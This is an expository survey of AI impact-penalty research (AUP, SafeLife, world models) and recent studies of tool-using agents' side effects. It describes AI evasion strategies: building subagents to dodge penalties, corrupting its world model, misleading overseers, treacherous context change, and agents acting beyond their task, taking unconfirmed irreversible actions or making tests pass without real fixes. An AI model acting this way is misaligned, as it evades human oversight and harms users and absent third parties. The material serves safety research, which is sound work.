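It's surprising that random goals work, since hardly any involve crates or people. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with its ability to achieve others. An agent that has been destroyed can't achieve anything, and one that has wedged a crate in a corner can reach fewer arrangements. If attainable utilities were unrelated, the designers might have to draw an enormous number of random goals to find one that penalized the side effect, but in the crate world five were enough.

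None of these worlds contained chance events, so the experiments tested which side effects AUP prevents but not how it treats unpredictable effects.

### The SafeLife experiments

SafeLife was a harder test because it has billions of possible states, chaotic patterns and random spawners. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* reports results from three tasks that involved building patterns and one that involved removing red cells. It again measures side effects by the damage to green patterns.

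The experimenters derived a single auxiliary goal from an agent's observations, because assigning a random reward to each of billions of states would have produced goals that no agent could learn. They let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained one neural network to compress what it saw into a single number and a second to reconstruct the screen from that number. The auxiliary goal was to raise the number. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do this and another 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

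Compared with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, AUP agents caused 39% as much damage on the building task with spawners, while earning 111% of the reward. On the easiest building task, they caused 28% as much damage. With more green cells on the board, they caused 63% as much damage and earned less reward, and on the removal task they avoided only about a quarter of the damage. The simple penalty on every changed cell protected green patterns better than AUP in the levels without spawners, but with spawners, agents trained on that penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

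The result with spawners is encouraging because yellow cells appear at random whatever the agent does, and AUP still let the agent work. But the experiment didn't isolate the reason. In a summary of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner listed as an open question why AUP did so much better with spawners than on the seemingly easier removal task. Results also varied a lot between sets of levels, and the main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on.

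Turner also couldn't explain why adding auxiliary goals made the results worse. More goals had helped in the grid worlds, but SafeLife agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one. One likely cause is that the agent hadn't learned the attainable utilities accurately. More complicated auxiliary goals were harder to learn, and agents with them usually caused more side effects.

Learning errors matter especially for unpredictable effects, because these effects cancel only in an accurate average. In the wheat example, suppose the AI has to learn from experience how much it could grow after cooling the building and after doing nothing. If it has seen ten years of each, the two averages will typically differ by about 0.7 units by chance alone. The AI needs about 500 years of each to reduce this error to 0.1, the size of the real changes in the table, and until then much of what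 the penalty measures is noise.

Like reachability penalties, AUP gives little weight to late effects. With the SafeLife agents' discount factor of 0.97, an event 100 steps ahead had 5% of the weight of an immediate one. The same paper warns that an agent may affect distant parts of the world without changing its auxiliary values. Raising the discount factor gives later effects more weight but makes the values harder to learn. In the 2019 crate world, performance peaked at 0.996 and fell as the discount factor approached 1.

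Researchers have continued to adapt the formula. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the attainable utilities with other scores and adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs. Turner has become less hopeful about using AUP to control very advanced AI. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he said that even if the limit on impact worked, competition would push companies to raise it a little further, and one of them would probably raise it too far. He still thought the method could stop ordinary robots from breaking things.

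### Impact on whom?

Turner had a more ambitious reason for measuring abilities. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019, written as TurnTrout), he argued that impact is a change in what agents can achieve and only incidentally a change in the state of the world. Rearranging stars that no one can ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us. A broken vase matters because somebody wanted to use it.

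He also pointed out that our sense of impact survives changes in how we describe the world. A $20,000 bonus feels like equally good news to someone who thinks in terms of cars and houses and to someone who has just learned that these are made of particles. But if the discovery is so unsettling that people wonder whether anything, such as love, has value, they also become unsure what counts as a big deal. Turner's theory explains this, since people who don't know what is worth achieving can't tell whether they have become more or less able to achieve it.

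On this view, lifting a finger has no impact at the time, because it gives nobody reason to expect to achieve more or less than before. If a tornado follows, the people whose houses it destroys suffer a large impact when it arrives.

The theory is also about people's abilities, whereas AUP measures the agent's. Filan raised this on AXRP with the example of a robot that breaks someone's vase, where the problem is that the owner can no longer put it on their table. Turner agreed that designers use the robot's abilities largely because they are easier to specify. He defended the substitution by arguing that people's loss is limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want. But he acknowledged that the two kinds of ability can differ. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*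 (2026) draws the same distinction and bases its safeguard on harm to the person in the AI's care instead of on the AI's options.

A penalty on changes in people's abilities would be more direct. But riceissa, commenting on TurnTrout's post, thought an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to compute it, and that an AI with that understanding might not need an impact penalty. Matthew Barnett replied that a rough understanding might be enough, because small mistakes in auxiliary goals are probably less dangerous than small mistakes in the goal an AI maximizes.

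John Wentworth raised a more fundamental objection. He argued that what people value is a function of things in their own picture of the world, some of which may not exist. Suppose someone believes in ghosts and wants them to be happy. An AI could preserve the happiness this person *expects* to be able to bring about, but that rewards deception, since the AI can keep the expectation high by making the person believe the ghosts are content. Or the AI could preserve the happiness the person can *really* bring about, but it's unclear what this would mean, since there are no ghosts.

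Turner accepted the objection and strengthened it with an example. If a driver is about to realize that the car is heading for a cliff, the driver's estimate of what is still possible will soon drop sharply, so an AI that wants to preserve that estimate would have reason to distract the driver. He conceded that the theory was not precise enough to serve as an AI's objective. AUP tries to avoid this problem by discouraging the AI from gaining the kind of power that would let it obstruct people, without requiring it to work out what they value.

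This answer addresses the first half of Wentworth's dilemma, because the AI's beliefs are the only ones in the AUP formula, so the AI gains nothing directly by fooling people. It helps less with the second half, because the AI computes its attainable utilities in its own world model, where it may also be planning for things that don't exist.

### Choosing the auxiliary goals

Filan also pointed out to Turner on AXRP that air consists of a vast number of molecules, but people care about its temperature and pressure, so the auxiliary goals shouldn't be about the positions of molecules. Turner replied that he wouldn't want goals about temperature and pressure either. He would use goals of the same type as the agent's main task, which usually concerns objects, and choose ones simple enough to learn.

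The size of the penalty depends on the type of auxiliary goal, as the room with one vase and W types of random weather illustrates. Suppose the robot discounts the future very little, and each auxiliary goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every combination of vase state and weather. The robot can't control the weather, so only the average reward across weather types matters, for a whole vase or a broken one. With many types of weather, both averages are close to 0.5 for almost every goal, so breaking the vase makes little difference. The penalty for breaking it is about 0.09 with ten types of weather, 0.01 with a thousand and 0.0003 with a million. By contrast, a goal that rewards the robot only for having a whole vase gives a penalty of 1, however many types of weather there are.

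So random goals over fine details don't bring the butterfly effects back, but they obscure the effects that matter. The butterfly effects return if the robot wrongly believes it can predict the weather exactly, as in the reachability example. Every action that disturbs the air then incurs a penalty of about 0.03 under a random goal about the weather alone, with a discount factor of 0.996.

At the other extreme, designers could choose a goal unrelated to the weather. Filan had argued elsewhere that, because of butterfly effects, an impact penalty needs a description of the world close to the one people use. Turner asked him what AUP would do in such chaotic cases if the only auxiliary goal were the agent's survival, with a reward of 1 when the agent is on and 0 otherwise.

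If the only auxiliary goal is for the agent to stay on, an action that moves a hurricane in some unknown direction incurs no penalty, because it doesn't change the agent's chance of staying on. Seizing control of the power grid does change that chance, so it incurs a penalty if the comparison includes a long enough wait. The penalty therefore ignores chaotic effects but discourages many ways of gaining power. However, it also permits any harm that doesn't affect the agent's survival, such as breaking vases or poisoning a river. Filan answered that the auxiliary goals in effect select a description of the world. If that description is too different from ours, the penalty will either rule out every realistic action or fail to prevent the harm we care about, as it does when survival is the only goal.

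### Subagents

Even well-chosen goals leave a loophole, which Armstrong described in *Appendix*, a forum post on how a subagent could become powerful. A subagent is a second agent that the first one builds. In Armstrong's example, a robot must reach a blue button at the far end of a long corridor, and it earns its reward when any robot presses the button. Alcoves along the corridor hold devices that permanently let a robot teleport. To prevent this, the designers choose a red button that only a teleporting robot could reach as the auxiliary goal.

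If the nearest device is k moves away, the robot needs k + 1 moves to press the red button, and the goal is worth γ^(k+1). With γ = 0.9, that is 0.73 at a distance of two moves and 0.81 at a distance of one. Moving toward or away from a device therefore incurs a penalty. If μ is large enough, the penalty works in this case, because the robot zigzags down the corridor, always exactly two moves from a device, and presses the blue button without learning to teleport.

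If the robot also has spare parts, it can build a subagent on a neighboring square without changing its own distance from the device, so the construction incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is finished, the robot does nothing forever, so under the stepwise baseline it never incurs another penalty. The subagent then walks to the device, learns to teleport and presses the blue button. This plan is better whenever walking down the corridor would take more than about three turns longer than building the subagent.

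The trick generalizes because attainable utility depends on what would happen if the robot dropped its task and pursued an auxiliary goal. The robot can program the subagent to help or hinder it in that case, just enough to keep each attainable utility constant, and to act freely otherwise. The robot never pursues the auxiliary goals, so the subagent never has to help or hinder it. Keeping all the utilities constant is harder when there are many auxiliary goals, but a more capable agent also has more ways to do it.

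Changing the baseline only partly helps. Armstrong found that with a baseline of inaction from the start, a subagent undermines a rule against gaining an ability but not a rule against losing one. For example, an agent that must not become able to reach the red button can build a subagent that can reach it instead, but an agent that must stay able to reach the button can't give its legs to an independent subagent.

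Turner called this the main open problem in impact measurement. He suggested replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal and penalizing only increases in the agent's ability to achieve it, since that ability is why an agent seeks power. Armstrong replied that the agent could still keep its measured ability low by building a subagent that shares its goal and is programmed to restrain the agent. Krakovna objected that Turner's version would no longer prevent ordinary side effects, because breaking a vase, for example, seldom makes an agent better at its task.

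The loophole exists even when the robot is certain that its subagent will learn to teleport. A penalty that compared the probabilities of events with and without the robot's plan would count the teleporting as a large predictable impact. AUP misses this impact because its probabilities describe what would happen if the robot headed for the red button, which the robot doesn't plan to do.

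## How does the world model decide what an agent can be asked to avoid?

An impact penalty compares two forecasts, one with the action and one under the baseline, and the agent's own world model produces both. An event therefore affects the penalty only if the model represents it, and only by as much as the action changes its probability in the model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term *world model* for several things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. But the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid changing anything its model leaves out.

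Suppose a cleaning robot has to get rid of some used solvent. Pouring it down the drain earns a reward of 10, and taking it to a collection point earns 9 because that takes longer. The robot's model predicts a 2% chance that the fish in a nearby stream will die this week if the robot does nothing, and a 3% chance if it pours. The true chance after pouring is 70%, so the robot computes a penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.68. If the penalty's weight, μ, is 10, pouring scores 9.9 and the robot chooses it over the collection point. With the correct forecast, pouring would have scored 3.2. Raising μ above 100 would also have stopped the robot from pouring, but changing some harmless event's probability by 0.1 would then reduce an action's score by more than 10.

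Errors in the baseline matter just as much. If the model wrongly predicts that a factory upstream will probably kill the fish anyway, it might give them a 70% chance of dying with or without the solvent, and the penalty would be zero. Errors that shift both forecasts by the same amount cancel out. A model that gives 12% and 80% is wrong about both but still produces the correct penalty of 0.68. A model's overall forecasting accuracy is therefore not a reliable guide to the accuracy of its penalties.

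In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) warn against confusing simulated quantities with real ones. They argue that decisions based on best estimates of the real quantities are more robust than decisions that are optimal in an imperfect simulation. R is a simulated quantity, so an agent that minimizes it is optimizing inside the model.

### Limits of the system and limits of the agent

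Chaos limits how far ahead an agent can predict, however well it understands the system. Suppose three agents know the formula of the logistic map exactly but measure x to within 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. By the horizon formula, they can forecast about 10, 20 and 30 steps ahead, so a penalty on predictable impact can cover their effects only that far. Now suppose each agent pushes x from 0.3 to 0.3001. For the first agent, the push is smaller than the measurement error, and the total variation distance never exceeds 0.05. For the second agent, the distance is 1 until about step 20, and for the third, it is 1 until about step 30. For the penalty to cover effects at step 1,000, an agent would have to measure x to about 300 digits.

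A fourth agent measures x perfectly but believes that the map is 3.99x(1−x) instead of 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, it predicts that x will be 0.01 after eight steps, but the real value is 0.45. This agent needs the right formula, since its measurements are already perfect. Unless it allows for mistakes in its formula, it will also trust its forecasts for step 30 and penalize itself for effects that it wrongly believes it can foresee.

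The robot with the solvent is limited in this second way. Its error could have several sources, and one possibility is too little data. If it knows of only three earlier pourings, there is a 2.7% chance (0.3³) that the fish survived all three. A robot that learned about a thousand such hazards from three cases each would therefore wrongly judge about 27 of them to be safe.

More data won't help if the model lacks an important variable. Suppose one drain in 68 leads straight to a stream, and the rest lead to a treatment plant that removes the solvent. Averaged across all drains, pouring solvent down one raises the risk from 2% to 3%. A robot whose model doesn't represent where a drain leads will learn these figures, and its forecasts will be right on average. If it pours solvent down all 68 drains, its penalties will add up to the correct total of 0.68. But each drain adds the same 0.01, so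 the penalties give the robot no reason to treat the dangerous drain differently.

The data can also mislead the robot about cause and effect. Perhaps the workers who used to dispose of the solvent knew the stream and poured only during floods, which diluted it. The records then show fish dying after 3% of pourings, and a model that mistakes this for the effect of pouring will predict the same rate in a dry summer, when the solvent would be less diluted. Armstrong and Levinstein used ordinary conditional probabilities in their penalties for simplicity. They noted that designers who care about an AI's causal consequences might prefer to use the probability of an outcome if someone switched the AI on, rather than its probability given the information that the AI is on.

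All these limits affect R in the same way, by bringing two probabilities closer together. But the case for ignoring unpredictable effects is much stronger when chaos makes them unpredictable. Nobody could have predicted how the choice between two footsteps would affect next year's weather, so ignoring that effect doesn't make the choice any worse. The robot, however, could have found out where the drain leads by calling the water company.

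### Penalties on what the agent observes

Most experiments with impact penalties leave out many of the agent's limits. In the small grid worlds that Krakovna and Turner used, for example, the agent sees the complete state. Naiff and Goel propose a more realistic setting, known as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world still has states that change with certain probabilities, but the agent receives only observations, such as camera images. It knows neither the probabilities nor how the states produce the observations. Instead it has an imperfect learned model,

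T̃(next observation | observations so far, action)

The agent uses T̃ to forecast what it will observe if it acts and what it will observe under the baseline. An impact measure d then compares the two sequences of observations and returns a number.

Because d compares observations, the designers' choice of sensor locations affects what the agent can be penalized for. If no camera or chemical probe covers the stream, and nobody tells the robot about the fish, their deaths change nothing the robot will observe. Even with a perfect T̃, the measured impact of pouring the solvent would then be zero.

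Naiff and Goel leave open whether an agent could learn d from human judgments, whether this would be easier than learning what people want, and what a slightly wrong d would do. They give some grounds for optimism. People probably agree more about how large a change is than about whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler, for instance, would both have considered the invasion of Poland impactful. Overestimating impact would also do fairly little harm, since the agent would only get less done. They also ask how an agent might get around the measure, and whether anyone could prove that a restricted system, such as a language model or one that only answers questions, cannot. Finally, they ask what happens to a penalty when T̃ improves.

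### When the model improves

Some of these results are what designers want. Once the robot learns where the drain leads, its penalty for pouring rises from 0.01 to 0.68, so it takes the solvent to the collection point instead. In general, each improvement in the model extends the penalty to more of the agent's effects.

Ordinary actions also have more foreseeable effects in a better model, however, and this can saturate a penalty that worked well in testing. Suppose a harmless plan earns 9 and shifts the chance that each of many independent variables is 1 from 50% to 51%. A harmful plan earns 10 and fixes half of the variables. R is the total variation distance and μ is 5. The only thing that changes from row to row is how many variables the agent's model can track:

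| Variables in the model | R, harmless plan | Score, harmless plan | R, harmful plan | Score, harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 8.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 5.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.998 | 4.0 | 1 | 5 |

The agent chooses the harmless plan until its model becomes detailed enough, then switches. Safety researchers call this a *treacherous context change*, in which an agent behaves safely in every test but becomes unsafe later, perhaps when it is too capable for anyone to shut down. A penalty that counts every causal effect has the same weakness, because it can work while the agent's model is simple but saturate once the agent learns about butterfly effects.

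The saturation in the table still occurs when the penalty is restricted to predictable effects, because the agent can foresee all those small shifts. Averaging the changes over the variables prevents this saturation. R is then 0.01 for the harmless plan and 0.25 for the harmful one, however many variables the model tracks.

An improved model can also cause trouble by replacing the concepts that the designers used to define impact. Naiff and Goel discuss this problem, which Armstrong named *model splintering*. Each situation in the old model corresponds to several in the new one, and the old definition doesn't settle how to treat the differences. Suppose a penalty covers the number of trout in a river, and every trout was wild when the designers wrote the penalty. The agent later learns to tell wild trout from hatchery trout. "The number of trout" could now mean all of them or only the wild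 ones, and both readings fit every case the designers checked. If the agent counts them all, it can let the wild trout die and replace them with hatchery trout without penalty.

People go through similar changes. Naiff and Goel point out that someone who loses their faith may stop thinking of private blasphemy as a serious act. They want an agent's idea of impact to keep matching human intuition as the agent learns, but offer no method that guarantees this. One of their suggestions is to wait until the agent has a good world model and then use human ratings to train a separate classifier to recognize high-impact outcomes. This avoids splintering as long as the world model stays the same, but an agent that keeps learning after its release may replace the concepts that the classifier relies on. The agent could instead work out several ways of carrying the old measure over to the new model and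 consult people whenever the results differ. That would catch the trout problem if the agent thinks of both readings.

Defining the penalty over raw sensor readings also avoids much of the difficulty, because a temperature reading is still a temperature reading when the agent's theories change. But the penalty then covers only what the sensors can detect, and an agent could keep the readings steady by interfering with the sensors.

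### Corrupting the model

An agent could also lower R by making its world model worse. Naiff and Goel compare this with reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. They think the incentive to tamper with a world model is even greater, because doing so also helps the agent achieve its goals in the real world.

Suppose the robot has learned that pouring the solvent carries a 70% risk to the fish. Pouring now scores 3.2, and using the collection point scores 9. If the robot first changes its estimate of the risk from 70% to 3%, pouring scores 9.9. The stepwise inaction baseline doesn't penalize this change, because it compares changing the estimate and then doing nothing with doing nothing at all, and the fish are equally safe in both cases. At the next step, the robot evaluates pouring with the corrupted model. This resembles building a subagent,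 where a first step that looks harmless lowers the penalty for a harmful second step.

Overwriting the figure helps the robot only if the overwritten model scores the later steps. If the robot evaluates its whole plan with its current model, the plan includes a 70% risk to the fish and overwriting gains nothing. But if the robot has learned by trial and error to maximize the scores it receives, those scores will come from whatever model is in place at the time, and overwriting gains 0.9. An agent normally has a reason not to corrupt its model, since it needs accurate beliefs to do its job. That reason applies only to beliefs the task depends on, and the robot can clean just as well with false beliefs about fish.

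Designers could compute R with a separate copy of the model that the agent cannot change. But someone would have to update the copy for it to improve as the agent learned, and whoever checked the updates would have to recognize a corrupted one. Naiff and Goel assume in their own formula that the agent doesn't tamper with its model. An agent might also get a lower penalty without altering its model, by never finding out where the drain leads.

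### Whose forecast should count?

The definition of R allows the forecasts to come from a source other than the agent. If a chemist who supervises the robot knows that the solvent will probably kill the fish, a penalty based on the chemist's forecast is 0.68 whatever the robot believes. The robot can't lower this penalty by corrupting its own model, but it might still do so by misleading the chemist.

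But a penalty based only on the overseers' forecast would leave out any consequence that only the agent can foresee. In the election example, only the AI that has studied the voter can foresee how breakfast will affect the vote. The AI therefore has no impact on the election according to the overseers' forecast, even when it sets out to decide the result.

Designers could compute both penalties and use the larger one. The agent would then be penalized for the solvent because the chemist foresees the harm, and for the election because the agent does. However, it would also be penalized when either forecast wrongly predicts harm, so it would avoid some harmless actions. Using the forecast of Armstrong and Levinstein's ideal reasoner instead could make the penalty include butterfly effects again.

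Taking the larger penalty also requires an honest report of the agent's forecast, and overseers can't check the report against their own knowledge when the agent knows more than they do. Naiff and Goel describe the same difficulty in telling whether a given μ is safe, and connect it to *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when nobody can verify the answer.

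### What a competent agent must know

Many agents learn directly which actions to take and have no separate world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, people can still extract an accurate model of its environment from its behavior.

The proof assumes a finite environment whose probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the complete state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Its goals consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching one state eventually and another on the very next step. A goal may also offer a choice between such sequences. On every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one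 state to another. From the agent's choices alone, one can then compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate comes from offering the agent bets. Suppose someone gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a left button and then pour solvent 100 times with the fish dying at most k times, or press a right button and then pour 100 times with the fish dying more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for whichever result is more likely. If the fish die 70% of the time, its choice will switch from right to left when k reaches about 70, so the switching point reveals the probability implicit in its behavior.

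When P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 for goals of 10 sub-goals, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. The robot that put the risk at 3% was wrong by 0.67. An agent that met the theorem's conditions for goals of three sub-goals could not make an error that large.

For any fixed δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so an agent that can pursue very long goals must have an accurate model even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the next state need not have learned any of the probabilities. These results are encouraging for penalties on predictable impact, because the agents most capable of carrying out long and dangerous plans should also be able to foresee the most. But the bound applies to single steps, and errors can build up over a longer forecast. An error of 0.02 in the probabilities for each step can grow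 to as much as 0.2 over ten steps.

To test how much the result depends on the theorem's assumptions, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

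They suggest using extracted models to check the plans of agents that know more than their overseers. Strictly, the theorem recovers the true probabilities, but if we assume instead that the agent acts consistently with its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. Overseers could then read off the forecast that a penalty should use. The method would fail if an agent deliberately chose the wrong bets, because the agent would no longer meet the assumption of competence. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's behavior, so a penalty could still use a different and worse model inside the same agent.

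Several later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to agents that don't see the complete state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that a low average failure rate is enough. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs assume the agent knows which task or environment it faces, and asks what an agent without this information must store in its memory.

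Nayebi also proved that even perfect knowledge of how probable each outcome is after each action doesn't generally determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a lamp comes on at random half the time, whether or not a robot waves its arm. Waving may have no effect, or it may always reverse what the lamp would have done. The distribution distance is 0 either way, but the outcome distance is 0 if waving has no effect and 1 if it reverses the lamp. Competence at the tested goals therefore guarantees enough knowledge to compute a distribution distance but not an outcome distance.

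The theorems have serious gaps when applied to side effects, starting with rare events. If P is one in a thousand, n is 100 and δ is 0.1, the error can be almost five times as large as P, so the agent may treat a small risk of disaster as zero. Reducing the possible error to a tenth of P would require goals with more than 200,000 sub-goals. The theorems also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible changes such as broken vases and extinct species. So the bet about the solvent makes sense only if someone restocks the stream after every pouring.

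The most important gap is that an agent has to know only what it needs for its goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) earlier studied agents that adapt to changes in their environment, like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. They proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible after every change of a broad class, it must have learned approximately what causes what among the variables that influence its success. When its shortfall in performance is small, its errors about these causes are proportional to the shortfall. The original proof applied only to agents whose decisions don't affect their success by changing the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

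Cifuentes found a similar gap for agents with limited senses. The extended theorem relies on goals about the real state of the world. An agent whose goals concern only what it observes can be perfectly competent without knowing what causes those observations. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals don't depend on.

A narrow set of tasks is likely to leave predictions about side effects untested. Adding an impact penalty doesn't automatically fix this, because R depends on the forecast about the fish and stays the same whether or not they die. A robot can therefore become very good at cleaning and still believe that the solvent is almost harmless.

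## How well do current AI agents foresee what they change?

People already use AI agents that can predict some of their side effects much better than others. Most of these agents are language models with access to tools. The model reads a request, then writes commands that other software carries out to send emails, edit files or fill in forms.

The most direct test of an AI agent's foresight would be to ask the agent how likely an event is if it acts and how likely the event is if it does nothing, then check the difference against what happens. Its record at forecasting elections wouldn't be a substitute, because the agent doesn't influence elections. Recent experiments mostly measure what agents do, which depends on both foresight and restraint. An agent that deletes a file its user needed may have failed to foresee the loss, or it may have foreseen the loss and gone ahead anyway. A better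 world model would help only with the first problem.

### Do agents know what their tools do?

Kovalenko and Redchych tested small models in a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, email, a calendar and a task list. They labeled each tool by whether its effects can be undone. The models had to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, but they saw only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, not the labels. A program then replayed each run and counted the violations.

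Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and in 10% of the tasks it changed something unrelated to the request. It requested confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. In a simulated shop, where the irreversible actions were paying, canceling and refunding, the same model took only 7 of them without confirmation in 547 tasks, so it was already cautious about money. It could probably predict that people would read the emails they received, but this rarely led it to request confirmation before sending them.

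Training on correct examples from the office removed the violations there, but not in the shop, whose tools were new to the models. After training, the models completed about 80% of shop tasks, up from 74%, but the number of irreversible actions they took without confirmation rose from 7 to between 24 and 37. The trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks that involved buying something. When the simulated user then objected to the wording of the answer, the models paid again.

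Kovalenko and Redchych added the effect labels to the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples, so that the model couldn't just learn which names required confirmation. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance. In another version, they trained the model to recognize when none of the available tools could do what the user wanted. It turned down 90% of such requests on a standard benchmark instead of 75%, but its unconfirmed actions in the shop rose to 64, so understanding the tools better evidently didn't make it more careful with them.

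Some mistakes came from not knowing the present state. When one trained model had to schedule a meeting and two contacts shared a first name, it never asked which person the user meant, and it invited the wrong one in 22 of 45 tasks. It also deleted the wrong one of two calendar events with the same title in 12 of 29 tasks. An effect label can't prevent this kind of error, because the model may know exactly what deleting does and still choose the wrong event.

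Larger models have related problems. Li (2026) found that frontier agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of cases when they couldn't tell whether it had already gone through, or when they received the same request twice. Moving a meeting to Tuesday twice is harmless, but paying a bill twice is not. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, lets tool providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 registered tools and found that such marks are common but too coarse for an agent to predict what a particular call will do.

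A more ambitious approach is to simulate the result of an action. ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) replaces real tools with a language model that makes up plausible results, so that testers can watch an agent do something risky without consequences. An agent could use a similar simulator to preview its own actions, but a penalty based on the preview would cover only the side effects that the simulator included.

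### Harm to people outside the conversation

Deleting an event affects the person who asked for it, and that person can object. Agents find it harder to notice when they harm somebody who isn't there. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this with two agents, Alice and Bob, who work on separate tasks in the same codebase. Alice needs a change to a file that Bob owns. She is supposed to ask a reviewer, who approves only harmless changes, but the reviewer stops responding after two warm-up tasks. Bob can still edit the file himself, and he often does, although nobody tells him to help and he gains nothing by it. Choudhury and colleagues call such an edit a *favor*.

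Other teams' software also depends on some of these files. In a *trap* task, the obvious way to help Alice breaks one of those teams' services, but a more careful edit would satisfy her without breaking it. For example, a payments program keeps a numbered list of states that a payout can be in. Adding "in review" in the middle of the list changes the number of every later state, which breaks any service that relies on the old numbers. Adding it at the end is safe. The tests that the agents can run still pass after the harmful edit. Choudhury and colleagues counted a favor as harmful if an absent team's hidden tests failed and undoing only that favor made them pass again.

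Four models differed enormously in how many of their favors on trap tasks were harmful:

| Model | Harmful favors after harmless warm-up tasks | Harmful favors after trap warm-up tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 0% | 1.4% |

In the trap warm-ups, the reviewer could still reject harmful edits. Two such tasks were enough to make the first three models considerably safer afterwards. This suggests that the models could have foreseen much of the harm from the start but didn't check for it.

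Claude's result is harder to interpret. Claude may have predicted which services each edit would break, or it may just tend to add a new setting instead of changing one that others might use, a good habit that requires no forecast. Each trap task has a twin in which no other service depends on the file, so checking whether Claude chose the obvious edit more often in the twins could distinguish these explanations.

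### What a penalty for harm achieved

Choudhury and colleagues next tried to make GPT-6-Luna's favors safer. Each agent normally learns only its own score after a task, with 10 points for every hidden test it passes. In one condition, they added a penalty for harming an absent team. In two others, they left the score alone but told the agents about failures in other teams' software. *Raw feedback* listed all the files edited in the last round, while *causal feedback* identified the exact code that had caused the failure. Every condition had 200 trap tasks, and the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

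| Condition | Favors | Harmful | Safe | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

With the penalty, the agents did favors on 70.5% of the tasks, down from 77.5% without it, and Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes cooperation safer partly by reducing how often agents cooperate. But harmful favors halved while safe ones rose by 20, so most of the improvement came from choosing better edits. Causal feedback prevented harm about as well as the penalty and led to many more safe favors. Its advantage over raw feedback is small and could be due to chance.

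It isn't clear that losing points mattered much, because the agents in the penalty condition also received repeated feedback about the harm they had done, and feedback alone worked nearly as well. GPT-6-Luna may have mainly lacked the information that other teams existed and could be harmed.

This penalty also differs from a penalty on predictable impact in that the experimenters applied it after the damage had occurred. They could do this only because they had written tests for the absent teams. The agents still had to predict which edits would lose them points, so the remaining 24% reflects some mixture of poor foresight and too little concern.

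The penalty changed the agents' behavior in individual tasks. In the payments task, Bob noticed that adding a state in the middle would renumber the others and refused to endorse the edit. In a task about how long to keep log files, Bob had made a safe edit without the penalty. With the penalty, he said he had no objection but did not edit the file, while Alice kept asking the absent reviewer for approval.

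A third task required a larger share of a message queue. Without the penalty, Bob raised one service's allocation from 2 units to 6 but left the declared total capacity at 1,200 messages a second, which slowed every unit. With the penalty, he also raised the declared capacity to 1,680, which kept the rate at 120 messages per unit. Alice explained that this avoided the failure from an earlier task. But as Choudhury and colleagues point out, the edit changes only the declared capacity, and nothing shows that the real machines could handle the extra messages. The agents had learned to keep the tests from failing, which doesn't quite amount to foreseeing what would happen to the queue.

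Simple restrictions prevented all the harm without any forecasting. When Choudhury and colleagues told both agents to edit only what their own tasks required, the favors stopped, but Alice could no longer finish any of her tasks. When the reviewer was available throughout, there were also no favors, and Alice succeeded 93% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues describe, but did not test, a compromise in which an agent may help outside its own task if a reliable check shows that nobody else will be worse off. Such a check would have to identify everyone the edit could affect, which is the same problem the agent faces.

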